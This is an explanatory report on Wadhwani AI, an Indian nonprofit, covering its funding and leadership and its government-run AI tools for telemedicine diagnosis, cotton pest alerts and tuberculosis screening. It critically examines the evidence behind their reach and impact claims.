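# Wadhwani AI, the Indian nonprofit that builds AI for public programmes

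## The institute, its funding and its work inside government systems

Wadhwani AI (the Wadhwani Institute for Artificial Intelligence) is an Indian nonprofit that builds AI tools for health care, farming and schooling. Grants fund the work, and the tools run inside programmes that Indian ministries and state governments already operate. Most users are public employees, such as a community health officer in a village clinic or a health worker who screens for tuberculosis (TB) with a phone. The brothers Romesh and Sunil Wadhwani, Indian-American technology entrepreneurs, founded the institute in Mumbai in 2018. By October 2026 it had 450 staff and had delivered roughly 25 projects for central and state governments, according to Business Standard's *Over 80% of social-sector problems can be solved with AI* (2026).

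### Founding, money and legal form

Prime Minister Narendra Modi inaugurated the institute on 18 February 2018. The launch announcement, published by Punekar News as *Wadhwani AI launches in Mumbai* (2018), described a research institute that would have its own scientists and serve as a hub for researchers elsewhere. The Maharashtra government promised to help it identify problems and then to test and scale the solutions. Mumbai University was to help train people and planned a master's degree in data science. The founders committed 30 million dollars over the first ten years. The University of Southern California's centre for AI in society signed a partnership agreement during the same visit, according to its *AI for Social Good International Partnership*.

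The founders' $30 million over ten years comes to $3 million a year, and outside grants soon added to it. In November 2019 the Gates Foundation committed $4,990,516 over 51 months, according to its grant record, *Wadhwani Institute for Artificial Intelligence Foundation* (2019). MIT Solve's *Clinical Decision Support System (CDSS) for eSanjeevani* (about 2023), the institute's application to a competition for social ventures, gives a fuller list of donors. USAID, the American government's aid agency, made two grants in mid-2020: 48 months of support for TB work and 31 months for the response to epidemics. The Children's Investment Fund Foundation and Fondation Botnar paid for tools that measure small children with a smartphone. The Tides and H&M foundations supported CottonAce, the institute's pest app for cotton farmers. The application also lists Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm,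 as a past funder. It gives no sums for these grants, so the split between the founders' money and outside funding is unclear.

"Wadhwani AI" is a brand name. Wadhwani AI's *Terms of Use* for its cough-screening app assign the brand to the AI unit of the Lords Education and Health Society, a nonprofit with a registered office in Bangalore and a programme office in New Delhi. The app's privacy policy instead names the National Entrepreneurship Network, at the same addresses, although its footer names Lords. The Gates money went to a foundation in Los Altos, California, that bears the institute's name. None of this suggests anything improper, and an outdated privacy policy could explain why the two Indian names differ. Still, a patient trying to find out which organisation holds a recording of their cough would find two different organisations named.

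Wadhwani AI's first chief executive was P. Anandan, the founding head of Microsoft's research laboratory in India. Sameer Garde, who had run Cisco's business in India, succeeded him, probably in 2021, judging by an undated report, People Matters' *Ex-Cisco president Sameer Garde joins non-profit Wadhwani AI as CEO*. Shekar Sivasubramanian leads the institute now, but the date he took over is hard to establish. An old biography, Microsoft's *P. Anandan*, still lists Anandan as chief executive. Wadhwani AI's *AI for Humanity*, on the institute's own site, lists Sivasubramanian as "Head", while a speaker's profile, Global Economic Summit's *Shekar Sivasubramanian*, gives both "CEO" and "Head".

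### How a tool gets into a public programme

The institute works within existing programmes that ministries run with their own staff, software and records. It and government officials look for a step where AI might help. The institute then builds a tool, tries it out with the workers concerned, trains government staff and hands the tool over for wide use. It continues to support the tool and retrain the models after the handover. Public workers use the tool as an additional screen or app in their ordinary jobs.

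This work depends on access to government systems. The health ministry gave the institute access to the development environment and servers of its telemedicine service. According to the MIT Solve application, this shortens the time between building a feature and releasing it. The institute's engineers write code to fit a platform that the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), a government body, built and runs. At the time of the application, the institute was also adding models to two other health ministry systems: Ni-kshay, the online register of TB patients, and a portal for maternal and child health. In December 2025 the ministry told parliament, in an answer titled *AI Based Diagnostic Tools in Healthcare*, that Wadhwani AI gives technical support to the ministry's three "centres of excellence" for AI, all at large public hospitals.

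Broadly, the ministry owns the programme and the data, and the institute supplies the tool. The cough app is an exception. Under its terms of use, the app is jointly owned by the institute, which operates it, and the Central TB Division, the ministry unit that runs the national TB programme. Under the privacy policy, the two also jointly control users' personal data. The terms of use forbid users to reproduce the app's content without written consent, although the institute told MIT Solve that it open-sources all its products.

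Health accounts for most of the portfolio. Wadhwani AI's *AI for Healthcare* lists several tools for mothers and infants. Frontline health workers use Shishu Maapan, a phone app, to assess newborns for malnutrition. Another tool predicts which pregnant women are likely to miss check-ups, so that nurses can call on them first. HealthVaani is a chatbot that answers health workers' questions in Hindi, English or a mix of both. The maternal and child tools have been used only on a small scale so far, by about 2,000 village health workers in September 2026. The TB tools cover screening, laboratory tests and the follow-up of patients.

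MadhuNetrAI grades retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease so that non-specialist workers can decide whom to refer. It had served 7,100 patients at 38 facilities in 11 states by late 2025, according to the Ministry of Health and Family Welfare. Media Disease Surveillance scans news in English and Indian languages for signs of an outbreak and alerts district officials. It had published more than 4,500 alerts since April 2022, according to *Transforming Healthcare Delivery Through Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing from the government's Press Information Bureau. A newer project divides India into tiles of 500 by 500 metres, attaches disease, demographic, social and economic data to each, and estimates where a given disease is most likely to break out. Officials can then target vaccination and prevention there, Sivasubramanian told Business Standard.

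Outside health, the agriculture ministry is the main partner, and CottonAce is the best-known tool. The institute also has school apps that assess children's oral ability in several languages. Some of its work involves no tool. In November 2026, it began a 12-month AI skills course with LinkedIn for 2,000 small entrepreneurs in five north-eastern states, according to Rediff's *Empowering Northeast Entrepreneurs* (2026).

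### CDSS, from the clinic to the doctor

The tool with by far the most traffic is the Clinical Decision Support System, or CDSS. It sits inside eSanjeevani, the Indian government's national telemedicine service. Nearly all eSanjeevani consultations are assisted ones. A patient goes to a local health centre, where a community health officer makes a first assessment and, if the case needs a doctor, sets up a call with one at a larger hospital. This route carried more than 93% of consultations up to September 2023, as Sood, Lal and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption and utilization of India’s eSanjeevani national telemedicine service*, calculated from C-DAC's records. (C-DAC staff are among the authors.)

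The referral notes that clinics sent to doctors were the weak point. Many consisted of a single word such as "pain" or "headache", according to a policy note by Dua, in *eSanjeevani*. The institute reviewed more than 60 million past consultations and found the same problem, with symptoms recorded in free text and no common vocabulary.

When a patient arrives with a fever, the health officer now picks the symptom from a menu in a local language. According to Wadhwani AI's *Global Standards, Local Impact*, *bukhaar* and *jwaram*, two Indian words for fever, both lead to one entry in SNOMED CT, an international vocabulary of clinical terms. Multiple-choice questions then cover how long the fever has lasted, how it began and what else is wrong. Medical professionals wrote these questions and set their order, and the process uses no machine learning up to this point.

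The answers then go, as numbers, to a gradient-boosted tree model, a standard type that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the trees before it. The model scores every diagnosis on its list, and the doctor sees the few with the highest scores, in rank order, next to a summary of the symptoms. Some built-in rules withhold the list entirely, on the principle that showing nothing is better than showing a wrong result. The doctor talks to the patient and decides. The institute described this design to MIT Solve in about 2023, when it was also trying out language models for the same job.

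*AI Clinical Decision Support System (CDSS) for Teleconsultations in eSanjeevani*, a preprint from November 2025, describes how the institute's team built the system. From 64 million old consultations, the developers extracted about 220,000 records that matched SNOMED CT. Those records contained 29,000 different symptom entries, which the developers reduced to 115 for training. The form had grown to 300 symptoms by 2025. The list of possible diagnoses has grown much less, if at all. The 2023 application gave 31 diagnoses and a goal of more than 100, and the institute's site still listed 31 in autumn 2026.

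The quality of the training records is open to question. The institute says that hospital doctors were already coding their diagnoses in SNOMED CT, but Sood and colleagues state that the platform used no standard diagnostic codes. The most common "diagnoses" in their data include fever and headache, which are symptoms, so a model trained on such records can at best learn to reproduce what busy doctors typed.

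### What is known about its effects

CDSS went live in eSanjeevani in March 2023 according to the institute, and in April according to the Ministry of Health and Family Welfare. The ministry told parliament that 282 million consultations "benefited from standardized data capture" from the launch until November 2025. That figure counts consultations in which a health worker entered symptoms through the menus, whether or not a doctor saw a suggested diagnosis or changed a decision because of one.

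The Press Information Bureau briefing of February 2026 reports 12 million consultations "aided specifically by AI-recommended diagnoses", alongside the total of 282 million. Elsewhere it says all 282 million had AI-assisted diagnosis, which contradicts the smaller figure. The 12 million figure is probably out of date, because IANS's *AI-based solutions transforming public health system in India* reported the same number in March 2025, when the total was 196 million. By the March figures, the model played some part in about 6% of consultations. It is also unclear whether "aided" covers every case in which a list of diagnoses appeared on the doctor's screen, or only those in which the doctor picked something from it.

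No published study appears to have measured how often doctors accept the suggestions, how often the suggestions are correct in live use, or whether patients do better. The preprint's abstract claims better data capture, "enhanced diagnostic precision" and smoother triage, but gives no figures for them. In 2023 the institute promised a quasi-experimental evaluation with before-and-after measurements. Its example indicators were forms completed, errors in the forms, time to fill them in, usage and coverage, none of which measures patients' health. The member of parliament who prompted the ministry's answer had asked whether anyone had assessed the diagnostic efficiency of the government's AI tools, and for CDSS the minister replied with the number of consultations.

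Sood and colleagues cite a survey of eSanjeevani patients in the state of Jharkhand, in which 60% said they had recovered fully after a teleconsultation and 25% said they had recovered partly. But the survey covers 2021 and early 2022, before CDSS existed, and most colds and fevers get better anyway.

There is a decent case for the form itself. Doctors and patients spent an average of about 75 seconds in contact in September 2023, according to C-DAC, and a doctor with so little time surely gains from a clear summary in place of the word "pain". But the short contact time also makes it harder to rely on the doctor to check the model. C-DAC's figure excludes time spent reading the file, so doctors may have longer than it suggests, but nobody has shown that they consider the ranked list carefully.

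### What the reach figures count

The institute's headline statistic is reach, the number of people whose care, farming or schooling passed through a system that contains one of its tools. Reach does not measure benefit, and it varies greatly with the method of counting. On a single page, Wadhwani AI gives "20 Million Lives Impacted" for 2025 and more than 190 million individuals reached by January 2026. The institute did not grow tenfold between those two figures. CDSS alone had been involved in 196 million consultations by March 2025, so the 20 million almost certainly leaves out most of telemedicine and the 190 million includes it.

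By 30 September 2026 the institute counted 222 million people reached by its e-health tools and 5.1 million by its TB tools. E-health accounts for about 98% of that combined total, and CDSS must account for nearly all of e-health, since the eye-screening tools had screened only thousands of patients. The reach the institute cites is therefore largely the traffic of eSanjeevani, which the government built and staffs and which was already busy before CDSS was added.

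The number of consultations is also higher than the number of patients, because some people use the service more than once. In the Jharkhand survey, 31% of patients had done so. Sood and colleagues could not count unique users because, during the period they studied, the platform did not reliably track patients by an individual identifier. Official statements blur the difference, as when a government reply to the upper house (Rajya Sabha, 2025) gave eSanjeevani's running total of consultations as 338 million "patients". Some consultations may have had no patient. Dua relays reports of health workers who logged "ghost consultations" to meet targets, but gives no estimate of how many.

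The institute seems to make some allowance for this. In January 2026 it claimed 178 million people for all its health tools, well below the ministry's count of 282 million consultations two months earlier. Its page about CDSS, *Smarter Telemedicine Consultations*, gives a third figure, 234 million teleconsultations. The institute may be discounting repeat visits or working from a different set of records. Until it explains how it gets from consultations to people, 222 million is best read as a rough measure of traffic through the form.

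### Plans to 2030

Sivasubramanian told Business Standard in October 2026 that the institute plans to go from about 25 government projects to 80 within four years. Its workforce would rise from 450 to about 1,600, and investment would at least triple to ₹450 crore (4.5 billion rupees), though it is unclear whether that is a yearly sum. The institute has already grown quickly, from a little over 160 staff at the time of the MIT Solve application. Sivasubramanian expects to reuse models and software from one project in the next, which should make each new one cheaper. However, the plan works out at 20 people per project, compared with 18 today, so it does not yet reflect that saving.

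## CottonAce, the app that tells cotton farmers when to spray

CottonAce is an Android app that advises cotton farmers whether to spray, based on how many moths they catch. A farmer photographs the catch from a pest trap, and the app counts the moths. The main target is the pink bollworm, a moth whose larvae bore into cotton bolls and ruin the fibre. Bt cotton, a genetically modified crop that makes its own insecticide, once gave Indian farmers good protection against the bollworm. But the insect evolved resistance, and since about 2015 it has again been a serious pest in the main cotton areas.

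Farmers have only a few days in which to spray effectively. Spraying the moths achieves little, and once a larva is inside a boll, the spray cannot reach it and the boll is lost. Spraying too early wastes money and kills insects that keep pests down. Because the timing is difficult, many farmers spray often to be safe, which is expensive and sometimes poisons people.

A pheromone trap lures male moths with a chemical, and the catch indicates how many larvae will follow. Farmers usually send their counts to a local agricultural office or expert to interpret, and the reply takes a few days to a few weeks, according to *Pest Management in Cotton*, Wadhwani AI's report on the 2021 season. CottonAce is meant to cut that wait to minutes.

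### From trap to alert

The app's user, a "lead farmer", hangs two traps near the middle of an acre of cotton, a foot above the plants, and raises them as the crop grows. Monitoring starts 45 days after sowing. Once a week the farmer empties each trap onto a white sheet of paper, spreads out the dead moths and photographs them.

The app first checks that the photo shows a trap catch, then draws a box around each bollworm and counts the boxes. It compares the count with the economic threshold level, the pest count above which spraying should save more than it costs. Entomologists wrote the rules that turn the count into advice. A green alert means no bollworm moths, a yellow alert means a moderate number and a red alert means a large number. Yellow and red alerts come with a recommended pesticide and dose. The lead farmer passes the advice on to "cascade farmers", neighbours who do not use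 the app. The institute assumed that each lead farmer would have ten cascade farmers.

The threshold for spraying is a judgement. The usual figure is eight moths per trap per night, according to Ghate and Kulkarni (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence & Nature-Based Solutions in Agriculture*, a paper on the app's early trials. The trials used four because farmers often need some days to buy pesticide, or put off spraying for a festival or guests. A lower threshold gives an earlier warning but also leads to more spraying, even if the model counts the moths accurately.

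### The model and its errors

*Pest Management In Cotton Farms* (Dalmia, White and colleagues, 2020) describes the first version, which the team built at the institute. No suitable photos existed, so they had to collect their own. In 2018 extension workers (advisers who visit farms) took 2,469 photos in Wardha, a district of Maharashtra. Another 562 came from Tamil Nadu in the summer of 2019. Later that year the team tried an early version of the tool in Wardha and kept the 660 photos from that season for testing. Even experts found the moths hard to label, because they were used to sharp pictures of live insects and the trapped moths had lost scales, wings and eyes.

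The model is a one-stage detector, which predicts all its boxes in a single pass over the image. Two-stage detectors first propose regions and then refine them, which tends to be more accurate but much slower. Users also sent in photos that showed no trap catch at all, so the team added a second branch that rejects such images and asks for another. The two branches share their early layers and train together on one loss, a number that training tries to make small:

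L = L_conf + L_loc + L_validation

The first term penalises wrong labels, the second badly placed boxes, and the third mistakes about whether the photo shows a trap catch.

For each type of bollworm, the detector produces 200 candidate boxes, each with a confidence score, and the app discards those below a set threshold. This threshold is separate from the economic threshold, which applies to the final count. The team assessed it by what would happen to the farmer rather than by average precision, the usual measure for such detectors, which would have led them to set it at zero. A missed alarm is a failure to advise spraying when it was needed, and a false alarm is advice to spray when it was not. The table gives the rates that Dalmia and colleagues reported for the 660 Wardha photos, with the approximate number of photos behind each.

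| Confidence threshold | Missed alarms, of 33 photos that called for spraying | False alarms, of 627 that did not | Share of spray alerts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0 (0%) | 617 (98.4%) | 95% |
| 0.2 | 9 (27.2%) | 12 (1.9%) | 33% |
| 0.4 | 22 (66.7%) | 1 (0.2%) | 8% |

The paper's text wrongly describes a threshold of zero as the setting with few false alarms. The figures in the table make more sense, because a threshold of zero keeps every candidate box, so almost any photo looks like an infestation.

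The team preferred a setting of 0.2. At that setting, the model issued about 36 spray alerts, of which 12 were wrong, and gave no warning for nine of the 33 catches that called for one. With so few cases, the true rate of missed alarms could plausibly be from 15% to 45%. The one-in-three rate of wrong alerts comes from a season in which only 5% of photos called for spraying. Where moths are more common, a larger share of the alerts will be right, but there will also be more infestations that the model could miss.

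A bigger worry is how well the model carries over to new places and seasons. On photos from Wardha's 2018 season, which the team had set aside to tune the model, the 0.2 threshold missed no infestations. A year later in the same district, it missed more than a quarter of them. The Tamil Nadu photos, which contained very few moths, pointed to a threshold of 0.7, which would have missed about half the infestations in the 2018 Wardha photos. Dalmia and colleagues concluded that a team should collect sample photos from a new region before deploying there.

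Their other practical lesson concerned poor mobile connections. In the Tamil Nadu trial, on 17 phones, each photo took about 38 seconds to upload, nearly half the time the whole task took. Some farmers photographed the catch in the field, walked to a place with a signal, learned that the photo was invalid and had to walk back. So the team shrank the model from 132 MB to 5 MB, small enough to run on the phone without a connection. They repeatedly removed a batch of the neural network's filters (the units that respond to visual patterns) and retrained the rest, until about 80% of the filters were gone. The average error in the count rose only from 0.91 to 1.02 moths. However, they gave no missed or false alarm rates for the small version, which is the one farmers use. The institute has since trained the model on photos from four seasons and five states, according to Wadhwani AI's *Pest Management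 for Cotton Farming*, but it does not seem to have published new error rates.

### How much farmers used it

The largest documented rollout covered 60 districts in ten states during the 2021 kharif (monsoon) season, which begins with sowing around June. Twelve partners, ten nonprofits and two state governments, trained the farmers and supplied free traps and lures. They registered 9,609 farmers, and 6,284 people used the app at least once. Wadhwani AI reports this as 65% of registered farmers, which is slightly high because the Gujarat figure includes users who had never registered with a partner. Without Gujarat, the share is 59%. In Maharashtra it was 46% (1,215 of 2,649).

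Few people used CottonAce regularly. Users opened the app 1.8 times on average, while weekly checks would have meant a dozen or more. Farmers often missed checks because their children had the phone for schoolwork, it rained for days, or the login failed. Most stopped checking after the first picking, because spraying wets the open cotton and can cause fungus in storage. Some who did get an alert could not act on it because the app gave a pesticide's chemical name but not its brand, the local shop did not stock it, or they were short of money and labour.

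Infrequent trap checks seem a more serious limit than the model's error rate. The window for spraying lasts only days, so a farmer who checks the trap twice in a season will probably miss that window even if the app counts the pests perfectly.

Of the 9,619 alerts that season, 52% were green, 20% yellow and 27% red. Farmers and partners asked for better pest identification because the app was issuing alerts for photos with no pests.

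### The trials of 2020 and 2021

In summer 2020 the University of Agricultural Sciences in Dharwad found a statistically significant rise in income among farmers who followed CottonAce's advice. Later that year an outside agency surveyed farmers in four districts of Maharashtra, Gujarat and Telangana and reported higher profits and better cotton. Wadhwani AI gives no figures for either assessment.

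Ghate and Kulkarni report income gains of up to 22% for 2020. In Ranebennur, Karnataka, 38 farmers who followed the app's advice harvested 15.3 quintals of cotton per acre (a quintal is 100 kg), compared with 13.1 for 41 farmers who did not. The first group also got a better price, so their revenue was about 16,000 rupees per acre higher. But they sprayed three times at 3,500 rupees, while the others sprayed twice at 1,600. If those are costs per spray, higher spraying costs used up nearly half the extra revenue. The farmers also chose whether to follow the advice, and those who act promptly on pest warnings may well be better farmers in other ways.

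The second trial compared two villages in Wardha. App users in Pulai harvested 4.7 quintals per acre, and non-users in Narsula harvested 3.1. Most of that gap existed before the app, since Pulai had averaged 4.9 over the previous three years and Narsula 3.6. Yields fell in both villages, but the drop was 0.3 quintals per acre smaller in Pulai. Ghate and Kulkarni call this a 25% benefit because they divide it by the earlier gap between the villages. It is about 6% of Pulai's usual yield, and with only one village in each group, any local difference in soil or rain could account for it.

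In 2021 the institute ran a larger, non-randomised trial. It planned to cover all 60 districts, but many partners supplied no data or data too poor to use. That left 1,056 farmers, 577 of them app users, in 17 districts of five states. The five states did not include Maharashtra, which had the second-highest number of registered farmers.

| Measure | App users, all states | Control farmers, all states | p-value | State result that favoured users |
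|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolls damaged | 10.3% | 9.6% | 0.09 | Telangana: 2.3% against 3.2% |
| Sprays against pink bollworm | 0.91 | 1.05 | 0.14 | Gujarat: 2.6 against 3.55 |
| Yield, quintals per acre | 5.06 | 4.78 | 0.19 | Telangana: 6.6 against 5.99 |

None of the combined differences was statistically significant, and the app users did slightly worse on boll damage. Wadhwani AI emphasised the three state results and concluded that the app had improved pest management wherever a difference was significant.

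That conclusion is too strong. The report contains 14 comparisons at state level, and even if the app did nothing, there would be about an even chance that at least one would come out significant. Only the Telangana result on boll damage stays significant under a stricter cut-off that allows for 14 tests. But the analysis behind that result treats 11,880 bolls as independent observations, when they came from 594 farms, 20 from each, and bolls on one farm share the same moths, weather and sprays. Even a modest correlation of 0.1 among them would make the result non-significant. The Telangana yield figure comes from only 60 farmers.

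The data were also poor. The analysts entered zero for any missing value for damage, sprays or yield, so a farmer whose spraying nobody recorded could count as one who never sprayed. The institute acknowledged that this "may not be a correct assumption". The results are probably biased in the app's favour, both because partners chose the farmers partly for their willingness to take part and because the analysts left out some app users who had not followed the steps.

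One flaw could instead have hidden a real benefit, because some control farmers may have received the app's advice. Each control farmer came from the same village as an app user, and lead farmers were supposed to pass their alerts on to their neighbours. The report's glossary has a single entry for "Control or Cascade Farmer".

Ghate and Kulkarni accept that the 2021 experiment showed no significant benefit and blame unusually heavy rain, which kept pest numbers down. Elsewhere in the paper, they cite the same experiment as confirming their own results. The explanation makes some sense, since a pest warning is of little use in a year with few pests, and steady rain also makes the traps less effective. But it does not fit Punjab, where around 39% of bolls were damaged in both groups, and the institute had no rainfall data to test it. The paper is also not fully independent. Ghate works at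 the BAIF Development Research Foundation, a rural development charity, but the two thank the institute's first chief executive and several of the 2020 paper's authors in their acknowledgements.

The institute promised a more rigorous study for the 2022 season, but none appears to have come out. Its website still carries a headline that CottonAce cut pesticide use by 20%, and its current product page lists "70% Crop Loss Prevented", with no data for either. In both 2020 trials that Ghate and Kulkarni describe, app users sprayed more than the other farmers. In 2021 they sprayed 13% less, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

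### From Maharashtra to the national system

Maharashtra did more than any other state to get the app started. Its Wardha district supplied most of the first training photos and all the test photos. The state's Project on Climate Resilient Agriculture (PoCRA), which the World Bank financed, then tested the app with farmers. PoCRA agronomist Vijay Kolekar told the institute that they had found it helpful for timely decisions and that the project was extending it to five districts. PoCRA's first phase has since closed, according to the World Bank. The state also has its own pest surveillance programme, CROPSAP, and a newer AI app for farmers, MAHAVISTAAR, according to AgriTimes' *AI transforms pest surveillance for resilient Indian agriculture*. It is unclear whether either uses anything from CottonAce.

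In 2021 the institute aimed to reach more than 500,000 cotton farmers by the end of the 2023 season. It has published no count of app users since the earlier figure of 6,284. The app still seems to exist. Kotlarska (2026) described it in the present tense in May, and the institute offers it to governments and charities under an open licence as software they can adapt, though they must request the code. But the institute's newer overview, *Early pest alerts for crop protection*, does not mention CottonAce by name. It describes the cotton models as part of the National Pest Surveillance System, the agriculture ministry's app and web portal for identifying pests. A Google.org grant of $3.3 million in October 2023 helped pay for the move into ministry systems, according to Tractor News' *Google Grants $3.3 Million to Wadhwani AI's CottonAce App*.

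The government launched the surveillance system in August 2024. Wadhwani AI is one of several partners and supplies the cotton models for the system, which covered 66 crops in February 2026, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transforming Indian Agriculture* (2026). The institute says its farming work reaches more than a million farmers, but the system has far fewer direct users. It had about 30,000 in mid-2025, according to AgriTimes' *India eyes AI pest detection roll-out for farmers* (2025), and more than 10,000 extension workers were using it in 2026. The million presumably includes farmers who get advice through those workers, but the institute does not explain how it counts farmers.

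Only one study seems to have looked at what farmers do with the system's advice. Kumar, Prusty and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption and Compliance of AI-Enabled Pest Advisories*, surveyed 1,422 people in villages in Odisha that already used it. Farmers had followed 418 of 851 advisories, or 49%. They were less likely to act when the infestation was severe. For yellow stem borer, a rice pest, they followed 46% of the low-severity advisories and one of the ten high-severity ones, which called for costly insecticides. Under 3% of the respondents grew cotton, and the study did not measure yields. Still, CottonAce users had reported the same obstacles in 2021, and following a red alert also costs money.

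### Traps that count for themselves

The government's Central Institute for Cotton Research has developed a trap that farmers don't have to empty. A solar-powered camera photographs the moths on a sticky sheet every hour and sends the pictures over the mobile network to a server, where a model counts them. The trap is meant to remove the manual check that CottonAce depends on. Farmers "rarely count and monitor pests caught in traps", Y. G. Prasad, then the institute's director, said in Down To Earth's *AI to the rescue*. Ghate and Kulkarni also found that many farmers disliked the weekly check.

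One camera trap can serve a village. *AI Smart Trap for Area-wide Real-time Monitoring of Pink bollworm in Cotton* (Rameash, Waghmare and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers put one in each of 18 Punjab villages in the 2024–25 season and sent weekly voice messages to 28,190 cotton growers. Farmers who used the alerts sprayed 6.2 times on average, compared with 10.1 times for conventional farmers. Boll damage stayed below 10%, compared with earlier infestations of 30% to 65% in Punjab.

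Those effects are much larger than any CottonAce trial found, but the evidence is no more rigorous. The trap's developers wrote the report and do not explain how they chose the conventional farmers, and a comparison with past years cannot separate the effect of the traps from that of the weather. They also report 96.2% accuracy in detecting moths, but this cannot be compared with CottonAce's alarm rates because it does not measure how often the advice to spray was right. The agriculture ministry funded an expansion to 40 villages in Punjab, Haryana and Rajasthan in 2025–26. Nobody appears to have tested the two approaches side by side.

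## Tools for finding tuberculosis and keeping patients in treatment

Tuberculosis is a bacterial infection, usually of the lungs, that spreads through the air. Antibiotics cure most patients, but treatment lasts at least six months, and people who stop early can relapse or develop a drug-resistant strain. India has nearly a quarter of the world's cases. Some patients never get a diagnosis, some take drugs that do not work against their strain, and others abandon treatment or die during it. Wadhwani AI has built tools for each of these problems with the Central TB Division. They include a map for choosing which villages to screen, a cough app for choosing whom to test, an image reader for detecting drug resistance, and a risk model for choosing which patients to follow most closely.

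### The map of where to screen

Vulnerability mapping is meant to help state and district officials plan screening drives. The institute's models score each 500-metre tile of the country and then group the tiles into villages, cities and districts, as Aryan (2026) reported in *How Wadhwani AI Uses AI To Predict Disease Outbreaks*. For TB, the inputs are past cases from Ni-kshay, health surveys and geographical data, including population density, the use of clean cooking fuel, and rates of anaemia, tobacco use and child malnutrition. Officials see a ranking of places by risk in Ni-kshay.

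The map identified 158,000 high-risk villages and urban wards for a 100-day national campaign that began in March 2026. In its campaign guide, *TB Mukt Bharat Abhiyaan* (2026), the Central TB Division tells health teams to offer a chest X-ray to everyone over 14 in those places. Elsewhere, they screen people with symptoms and those in vulnerable groups, such as smokers, diabetics and the over-60s. Because of the model's score, a 30-year-old with no symptoms or risk factors may be offered an X-ray in one village but not in the next.

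The model may learn where health workers have looked for TB as well as where TB is. A village they seldom visit will have few recorded cases and could get a low score. The other indicators should partly correct for this, but the institute does not seem to have published a test of how well the scores predict cases.

The best-known results are rises in "yield" of 251% in trials in Haryana and 53% in Assam. They come from the exam-preparation site SuperKalam, whose *How AI maps are helping India find hidden TB cases* summarises a newspaper article. No official report or study with these figures appears to be public. The summary does not define yield or give the number of cases, but it does mention that health workers in Haryana's high-risk villages switched to screening everyone and tried to X-ray every adult.

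That switch could explain much of the rise. X-rays find tuberculosis in people without symptoms, who made up 35% of the 2.7 million new cases that the national programme found between December 2024 and December 2025. If yield means cases per village, screening more people with a better test would raise it in any village. If it means cases per person screened, the figures are stronger evidence for the map, though the change of test still matters. A fair trial would use the same X-ray screening in villages chosen using the map and in villages that local officials chose without it.

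Later figures have the same weakness. Maharashtra found 6,111 new patients in the campaign's first 35 days, according to Lokmat Times' *Alarming! TB tightens grip on Maha; 11,000 villages on high alert* (2026), but the state would have found some new patients in any 35-day period.

### Cough Against TB

Health workers usually screen for TB by asking about symptoms such as a long cough, fever, weight loss and night sweats, but these questions miss many cases. Estimates of their sensitivity, the share of people with TB they flag, vary widely. *A dataset of Solicited Cough Sound for Tuberculosis Triage Testing* (Huddart, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) cites 42%, while *AI-enabled tuberculosis screening in a high-burden setting using cough sound analysis* (Ma, Mirheidari and colleagues, 2025) cites 71%.

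Cough Against TB screens people for tuberculosis using their symptoms and the sound of their cough. TB inflames the airways, which may change how a cough sounds. A community health officer uses a phone to record the patient coughing and enters the symptoms. A model combines the two into a risk score, and the app shows whether the person has presumptive TB, meaning they need a laboratory test. Most cough models first convert the recording into numbers that describe which frequencies are loud at each moment, but Wadhwani AI has not published its own method in detail. The health workers' version runs offline and needs no extra equipment, which is an advantage in the hill villages of Mizoram and Nagaland, where it is in use. A separate self-check version for the public needs an internet connection.

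According to Wadhwani AI, health workers had screened over 100,000 people with the app in 25 districts of nine states by September 2024. Wadhwani AI's *Using the Sound of a Cough to Fight a Global Epidemic* reports that the total had reached 122,000 by July 2025, and that the app had flagged 20,815 of them, or 17%. The Ministry of Health and Family Welfare gave a total of 162,000 for March 2023 to November 2025.

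These numbers are small compared with the 47.5 million chest X-rays the national programme took in about 13 months. Many trained workers barely use the app. In Haryana, 1,119 workers had registered by March 2026, 13 months after the launch there, but together they had screened only 711 people, according to ThePrint's *Haryana uses AI to speed up TB elimination* (2026).

The government's main claim for the app is an "additional yield" of 12–16%, meaning TB cases that conventional screening would have missed. The Ministry of Health and Family Welfare made the claim in March 2025 in *Measures taken by the government to use AI*, without naming a study, place or period. It repeated the figure in its answer to parliament that December, again without naming a study, and none seems to be public.

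An additional yield also means little without the number of extra tests, because any second screen finds more cases if it sends more people to the laboratory. If health workers asked about symptoms and also tested a random 17% of everyone, the same share that the app flags, the random tests would add about 7% to the number of cases found if the symptom questions catch 71% of cases, and about 23% if they catch only 42%. The ministry's figure of 12–16% falls within this range, so it cannot show that the app does better than random selection, although it very likely does.

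Cough Against TB seems to have no published figures for sensitivity or specificity (the share of people without TB whom a screen correctly clears). Stop TB Partnership's *AI-Powered Cough Analysis and Monitoring* describes an April 2024 literature search by an international TB body that found published studies of four named cough products. Cough Against TB was not among them. The Indian Council of Medical Research (ICMR), the government's medical research body, was reportedly validating the app in December 2025, but no result appears to have come out.

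The World Health Organization (WHO) wants a community screening test for TB to have at least 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. Even a test that meets this target sends many healthy people to the laboratory. As an illustration, which does not use the app's own accuracy, take 100,000 people of whom 0.5% have TB:

- Of the 500 people with TB, the test flags 450 and misses 50.
- Of the 99,500 without it, the test flags 30%, or 29,850.

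In this example, the tool flags 30% of people, and only about one in 67 of those flagged has TB. Cough Against TB flags 17%, so its specificity is probably above 80%, provided that few of those screened had TB. But the share it flags does not measure how many cases it misses.

Those misses matter because some health workers use the app to decide whom not to test. RL Chungnungi, a health officer in Mizoram, told the institute that if the app does not flag patients, "we don't need to proceed with testing". Used that way, the app replaces the symptom questions instead of adding to them, and a person with TB may go home untested because the app did not flag them. The ministry's figure for additional yield would then no longer apply, since it presumably counts cases found on top of conventional screening.

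### Other cough apps, and X-rays in Delhi

*Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence for tuberculosis detection from cough sounds* (Sahoo, Sahoo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of other cough models. Combined results from seven studies showed 91% sensitivity and 89% specificity, well above the WHO target. But 13 of the 14 studies tested their models only on recordings, outside routine care, and ten had a high risk of bias in how they selected patients.

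In a study of 500 people at two hospitals in Zambia, Ma and colleagues measured how often their model scored a person with TB higher than a person without it. Using sound alone, it did so 90% of the time when the other person was healthy and 80% when the other person had a different lung disease. Adding symptoms raised the first figure to 99.9%, but only because the researchers had chosen healthy people with no symptoms. Testing a model on many healthy volunteers will therefore make it look more accurate than it would in a clinic full of coughing patients.

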